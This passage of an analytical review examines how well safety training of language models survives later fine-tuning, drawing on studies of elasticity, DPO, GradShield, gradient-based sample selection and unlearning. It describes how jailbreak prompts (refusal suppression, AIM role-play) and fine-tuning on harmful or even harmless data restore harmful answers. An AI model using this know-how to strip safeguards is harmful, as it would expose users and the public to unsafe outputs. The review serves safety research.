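| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

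Keyword matching counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, and some of the answers it counted were incoherent text that happened to use words from the request. Every judge labeled some answers harmful that a single sample per request would have missed. The manual review is the best evidence that some of these extra answers were actually harmful, but it relied on one person's subjective judgment.

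False positives could also account for part of Angell and colleagues' results, but their data limits how large that part can be. The judge flagged at least one answer for 74.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. Even if all of the Olmo flags were mistakes, the judge would have to make many more mistakes on Llama's answers to explain the 74.0%. Judges can err more often on one model's style than on another's, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

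Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem of judge errors. In the toy example, a refusal has a weight of 2.5, thousands of times the weight of a harmful answer. If the judge mislabels a single refusal among 1,000 samples as harmful, the error adds 0.0025 to the estimate, 25 times the true total. A researcher could catch many such errors by reading the few flagged answers with the largest weights.

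### A residual rate is not a reduction

Angell and colleagues sampled only the tuned models, so their results show how likely harmful answers remained after safety training, but not how much the training reduced that likelihood. The Safe RLHF figures compare the same model before and after tuning, but without repeated sampling of each request. Measuring the reduction in rare harmful answers would require sampling the untuned models in the same way as the tuned ones.

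The share of requests with at least one harmful answer would be a poor measure for this comparison. If training cut the probability of a harmful answer to a request from 50% to 0.1%, both models would almost certainly give at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so the measure would not show the 500-fold improvement. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore compatible with safety training that worked very well.

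A better method would estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request before and after training, then report both the fall in the average probability and the average fall in log-probability. For example, if two requests both start at 50%, and training lowers one to 0.01% and the other to 10%, the average harmful rate falls from 50% to 5%, or 2.3 nats, while the average fall in log-probability is 5.1 nats.

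The released OLMo checkpoints would suit such a test. The tuned checkpoints would need most of the computation, because the base model gives harmful answers so often that a few hundred ordinary samples per request are usually enough.

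## How quickly later fine-tuning restores harmful responses

The measurements so far describe models right after safety training. Developers often fine-tune a released model again on their own data, which can make harmful answers more likely even when that data is harmless. The increase depends heavily on the test. In one DPO-trained model, the rate of harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point on plain requests and by 80 points under a jailbreak prompt.

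### Forward and inverse training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. They call this elasticity and divide it into resistance, in which a pre-trained model is hard to change, and rebound, in which a fine-tuned model reverts quickly.

They tested resistance as follows:

1. Split an SFT dataset into three equal parts and train a pre-trained model on them in turn, saving a checkpoint after each part.
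2. Let each checkpoint answer a set of held-out prompts.
3. Train an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (forward training), and a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers (inverse training).
4. Compare the training losses.

Inverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. These are the results for the first and third checkpoints on the safety dataset:

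| Model | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 0.0038 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 | 0.0142 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 | 0.0432 |

If the losses are averages per token, as is usual, these gaps come to between 0.8 and 8.6 nats over a 200-token answer.

Inverse training consistently has the lower loss, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model is easier to move. The loss on another model's answers combines how unpredictable those answers are with how far the model in training is from the model that wrote them. If the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text, inverse training would have the lower loss even without any pull towards pre-training. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help rule this out.

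To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They scored the results with a learned cost model. Models with more safe training started out safer, but with a little unsafe training their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models with less safe training. The decline then levelled off. The pattern was the same for film reviews, with positive and negative reviews in place of safe and unsafe answers.

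The first drop was steeper in larger models (comparing Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pre-training (comparing TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

The most surprising result is that the models that started out safer ended up less safe. A higher starting point explains why safety dropped further, but not why it ended at a lower level. However, the second stage trained on unsafe answers, so a model that learned them would move towards both the new data and the pre-training distribution. Larger models and models with more pre-training may also learn from fewer examples, which would make the initial drop steeper without any rebound.

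### The argument from data compression

The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a compressor. A text with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so training that makes a dataset more likely also makes it more compressible. Ji and colleagues assume that the model compresses all its training data jointly, as one mixture:

p_mix = (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + N₃p₃) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

The theorem covers fine-tuning on a small amount of new data. As that amount grows, compression of the alignment data changes faster than compression of the pre-training data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of pre-training data to alignment data. With 1,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data would change on the order of 1,000 times as much. The paper compares this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

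The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in each follow a Pareto distribution (a heavy-tailed curve) with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

Joint compression seems a more serious problem, because real training happens in stages and the latest stage has a large influence. Suppose the pre-training text complies with harmful requests 90% of the time and the alignment text 10% of the time. If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training text, the mixture complies 89.92% of the time. A model that matched this mixture would be unsafe even before further fine-tuning, unlike a real chat model that refuses most harmful requests.

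The direction of the effect is also doubtful. The paper defines the normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise in it means better compression and a higher likelihood. Under the theorem, this quantity rises for the alignment data, yet Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as damage. In the example, adding new data with 50% compliance, in the same amount as the alignment data, lowers the mixture's compliance to 89.88%, slightly closer to that of the alignment data. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that further fine-tuning undoes alignment, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

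### DPO before and after harmless fine-tuning

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran DPO at β = 0.1 on three chat models, using 5,406 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer. They then fine-tuned the versions of each model with and without DPO on 20,000 ordinary, harmless instructions from a public dataset.

The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful before and after the ordinary fine-tuning. "Refusal suppression" is a prompt that discourages the usual refusal phrases, and "role-play" is the AIM jailbreak.

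| Model | Plain requests | Refusal suppression | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no DPO | 6.1 → 20.4 | 34.9 → 51.9 | 83.3 → 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO | 0.0 → 8.0 | 0.3 → 17.0 | 1.3 → 41.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no DPO | 1.9 → 1.0 | 29.7 → 35.8 | 16.6 → 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 1.0 → 1.9 | 0.0 → 14.7 | 0.0 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no DPO | 0.3 → 1.3 | 21.7 → 30.4 | 23.3 → 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 0.3 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 13.1 | 6.7 → 86.9 |

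On plain requests, only the smallest model clearly got worse. The changes in the other two amount to two or three answers out of about 313, and the judge mislabelled 2.3% of safe answers in a hand-checked sample. Someone who tested only plain requests could conclude that the larger models had stayed safe.

Most of the 80-point jump in Qwen2.5-14B can't be attributed to losing DPO's effect, because the version without DPO rose by 73 points. The gap between the two versions' harmful rates, measured in nats, is a better measure of DPO's own effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO's advantage shrank from 4.8 nats to 1.1 under refusal suppression. In Qwen2.5-14B, it shrank from 1.5 to 0.8 under refusal suppression and from 1.2 to 0.1 under role-play. Llama still had an advantage of 2.6 nats under role-play, but this can't be compared with its advantage before fine-tuning because its starting rate was zero.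 DPO usually still helped after the harmless fine-tuning, but by much less.

A general drop in refusals can't explain all of this. The DPO version of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused fewer safe prompts after fine-tuning (32.4%, down from 69.2%), but Qwen2.5-14B refused more of them (10.8%, up from 5.2%) even as it complied with almost every role-play prompt.

Guan and colleagues also tested steering methods, which shift the model's activations as it generates text and leave its weights unchanged. The most effective method lost about as much protection as DPO under refusal suppression (the harmful rate rose 16 points, against 13 for DPO) and somewhat less under role-play (29 points, against 41). Individual results varied widely around these averages. In Llama under role-play, steering at layer 16 became more effective after the fine-tuning, with the harmful rate falling from 15.3% to 9.9%. Steering at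 layer 8 was more effective at first, but its harmful rate rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. Some experiments used only one training seed, so the exact figures for each model may not be very stable.

### How fast a refusal opening gives way

Fine-tuning on harmful data restores harmful responses much faster. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data that included harmful answers and tracked the most likely first token of their responses to harmful requests. At the start, that token was "I" for every request in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. "Sure" had replaced it for almost all requests within 10 to 15 training steps in Llama-3.1 and Qwen, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2.

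In a related run on Llama-3.1-8B, where one in eleven training examples was harmful, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 4% to 98%. Any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a non-refusal, but GPT-4.1 also rated the answers 4.96 out of 5 for harmfulness on average.

Fine-tuning does not always undo safety training within 10 to 25 steps. When Hu and colleagues trained only on harmless data, the harmfulness rating stayed near 1, the lowest possible. However, even 100 examples with no openly harmful content, mixed into ordinary data, raised the share of requests not refused from 0% to 75%, averaged over five seeds.

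Developers can try to directly limit how much fine-tuning lowers the likelihood of safe answers, as Entesari and Fazlyab propose. Their method adjusts any update that might leave more than 5% of safe answers more than 0.1 nats below their starting log-probability. The limit is approximate because each step checks only a small batch of safe answers.

They first ran SFT on safe answers, then fine-tuned the models on a sentiment task in which half the examples were harmful. Their main results are harmful rates, in percent, and not the losses in nats:

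| Model | Original | After SFT on safe answers | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 77.6 |

The limit kept each model about as safe as it was before the harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that keeping the likelihood of safe answers from falling protects behaviour. But that starting point was poor, because the SFT on supposedly safe answers had made two of the three models more harmful than the originals. The method also keeps using safe answers to correct its updates, so part of the benefit may come from what is effectively continued safety training.

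### A pull back to pre-training, or ordinary forgetting

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions is very unlikely to teach a model how to commit crimes, so if it raises the rate of harmful responses, the ability to give them must have survived safety training. A similar ability survived in GPT-2, whose toxicity returned when researchers amplified a few neurons. That the ability survives doesn't explain why harmless data makes the model use it again.

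Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for a pull towards pre-training. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples at a time and selected the examples by gradient size. A large gradient generally means that the example's answer is far from what the model would have written. They then measured how far each model was from its pre-trained version and from its original aligned version:

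| Model and examples | Harmful rate | KL to pre-trained model | KL to aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before fine-tuning | 3.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 2.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
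| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, high gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

In both models, the examples that did the most damage also left the model closest to its pre-trained version. Bach and colleagues cautiously describe this as consistent with elasticity. But fine-tuning on random examples tripled Llama's rate of harmful responses while leaving the model five times closer to its aligned version than to its pre-trained one, so it became less safe without returning to its pre-training distribution. Qwen ended up closer to its pre-trained version, but we can't tell how far it had moved without knowing the distance before fine-tuning.

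Ordinary forgetting could produce the same table. Many of the high-gradient examples were classification tasks or short factual questions with terse answers, whereas chat models tend to answer at length. Learning to answer tersely moves a model away from its aligned version, and may move it closer to the pre-trained one simply because the pre-trained model never learned the chat style.

The direction of the weight updates is also inconclusive. Bach and colleagues compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pre-trained ones, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for high-gradient examples and 0.104 for moderate ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In the middle layers of both models, there was no clear difference.

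The two explanations predict different results when a model trains on its own answers to harmless prompts. These answers contain nothing new, and if they are sampled randomly, their average gradient is zero. The model should then forget little, but a pull that acts under any further training should still have an effect. Training on low-gradient examples roughly approximates this test. In another comparison, it left Llama with a harmful rate of 13.3%, against 18.3% for moderate-gradient examples, and low-gradient examples also gave the lower rate in two Qwen models. This favours forgetting, though smaller gradients also mean smaller updates, which would weaken a pull as well.

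Both explanations are compatible with safety training having made only a shallow change. If it mostly altered the first few tokens of a response, a small update affecting those tokens would be enough to undo it. This would explain why the first word switches so quickly from "I" to "Sure", but not why only some harmless datasets cause damage.

### Relearning after unlearning

Experiments on unlearning suggest that harmful responses may also return because the new data has the same form as the suppressed text. Unlearned material can return during later fine-tuning, an effect called relearning, even when the new data doesn't contain the forgotten answers.

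Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget ten of the fictional authors in TOFU, then checked whether it could still give an author's full name when asked. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two harmless sets:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. These questions and answers contain the authors' names.
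- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

The same-form set restored the forgotten names more than the same-topic set did under all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the same-form set brought the names back within a few updates, while the same-topic set never did, even though it contained them.

The likelihoods help explain why. Yoon and colleagues split the answers into template tokens ("The full name of the author is") and keyword tokens (the name itself). During unlearning, the average negative log-probability of the template rose more than that of the name. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the template, and fine-tuning on data of the same form restored it, so the model could produce the name again.

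They then repeated the unlearning with questions reworded in many ways. The two kinds of token now lost probability about equally, and the names didn't return after 50 steps of unlearning. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the effect disappeared when they changed the suspected cause.

Earlier work had concluded that shared topic was what mattered. Yoon and colleagues argue that this was partly because the larger, more relevant datasets had received more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps, the advantage of relevant text mostly disappeared. On one benchmark about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about the books. Filler can't teach a model about Harry Potter, so the training must have disturbed the suppression. (They reported the best score at any step, which would favour a dataset whose scores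 fluctuate a lot.)

The same mechanism could apply to safety. Ordinary instruction datasets pair requests with direct, helpful answers, the same form as a harmful request followed by compliance. Fine-tuning on them might therefore restore direct answers to harmful requests too. This would fit the finding that harmful responses rose after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions in Guan and colleagues' runs but not in Hu and colleagues' harmless runs, if the latter used only dialogue summaries. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to compare them properly. Yoon and colleagues do report that safety-training methods such as DPO, when used for unlearning, were far more vulnerable to same-form data than the unlearning methods were.

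Forgetting and shared form currently seem to explain the harmless-data results better than a general pull towards pre-training does. These two explanations overlap, since both depend on what the new data contains. The pull may still contribute, but its supporters would need to show it in a case where neither of the other two applies.

### From the opening token to the full harmful answer

Under greedy decoding, a model's behaviour can change completely as soon as "Sure" replaces "I" as the most likely first token, but this change doesn't show how likely any particular harmful answer has become.

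If fine-tuning raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.1% to 90% and nothing else changes, every answer that begins with "Sure" gains 6.8 nats. That would make harmful answers roughly as likely as they were originally if safety training had lowered only the probability of their openings. But in Kumar and colleagues' DPO runs, harmful answers lost an average of 267 nats between positions 20 and 100. A gain of 6.8 nats is less than 3% of that loss, so the original harmful answers would remain extremely unlikely even if the model complied again in different words.

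A response that begins with "I" may also not be a refusal. Hu and colleagues rewrote their harmful training answers so that each began "I can help with this." After fine-tuning on these answers, the model refused none of the test requests. Its pre-softmax score for "Sure" still rose, although none of the harmful training answers began with that word.

Measuring how much of the original likelihood returns would require scoring the same harmful answers before safety training, after it, and after later fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues come closest, because they followed the target answers through both unlearning and relearning. But they report the ratio between template and name tokens, not the total, and their answers are about fictional authors. For harmful answers, scoring the opening and the continuation separately would be most useful. If the rate of harmful responses recovered while the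 continuations stayed unlikely, the later fine-tuning would have restored the behaviour without making the suppressed texts likely again.
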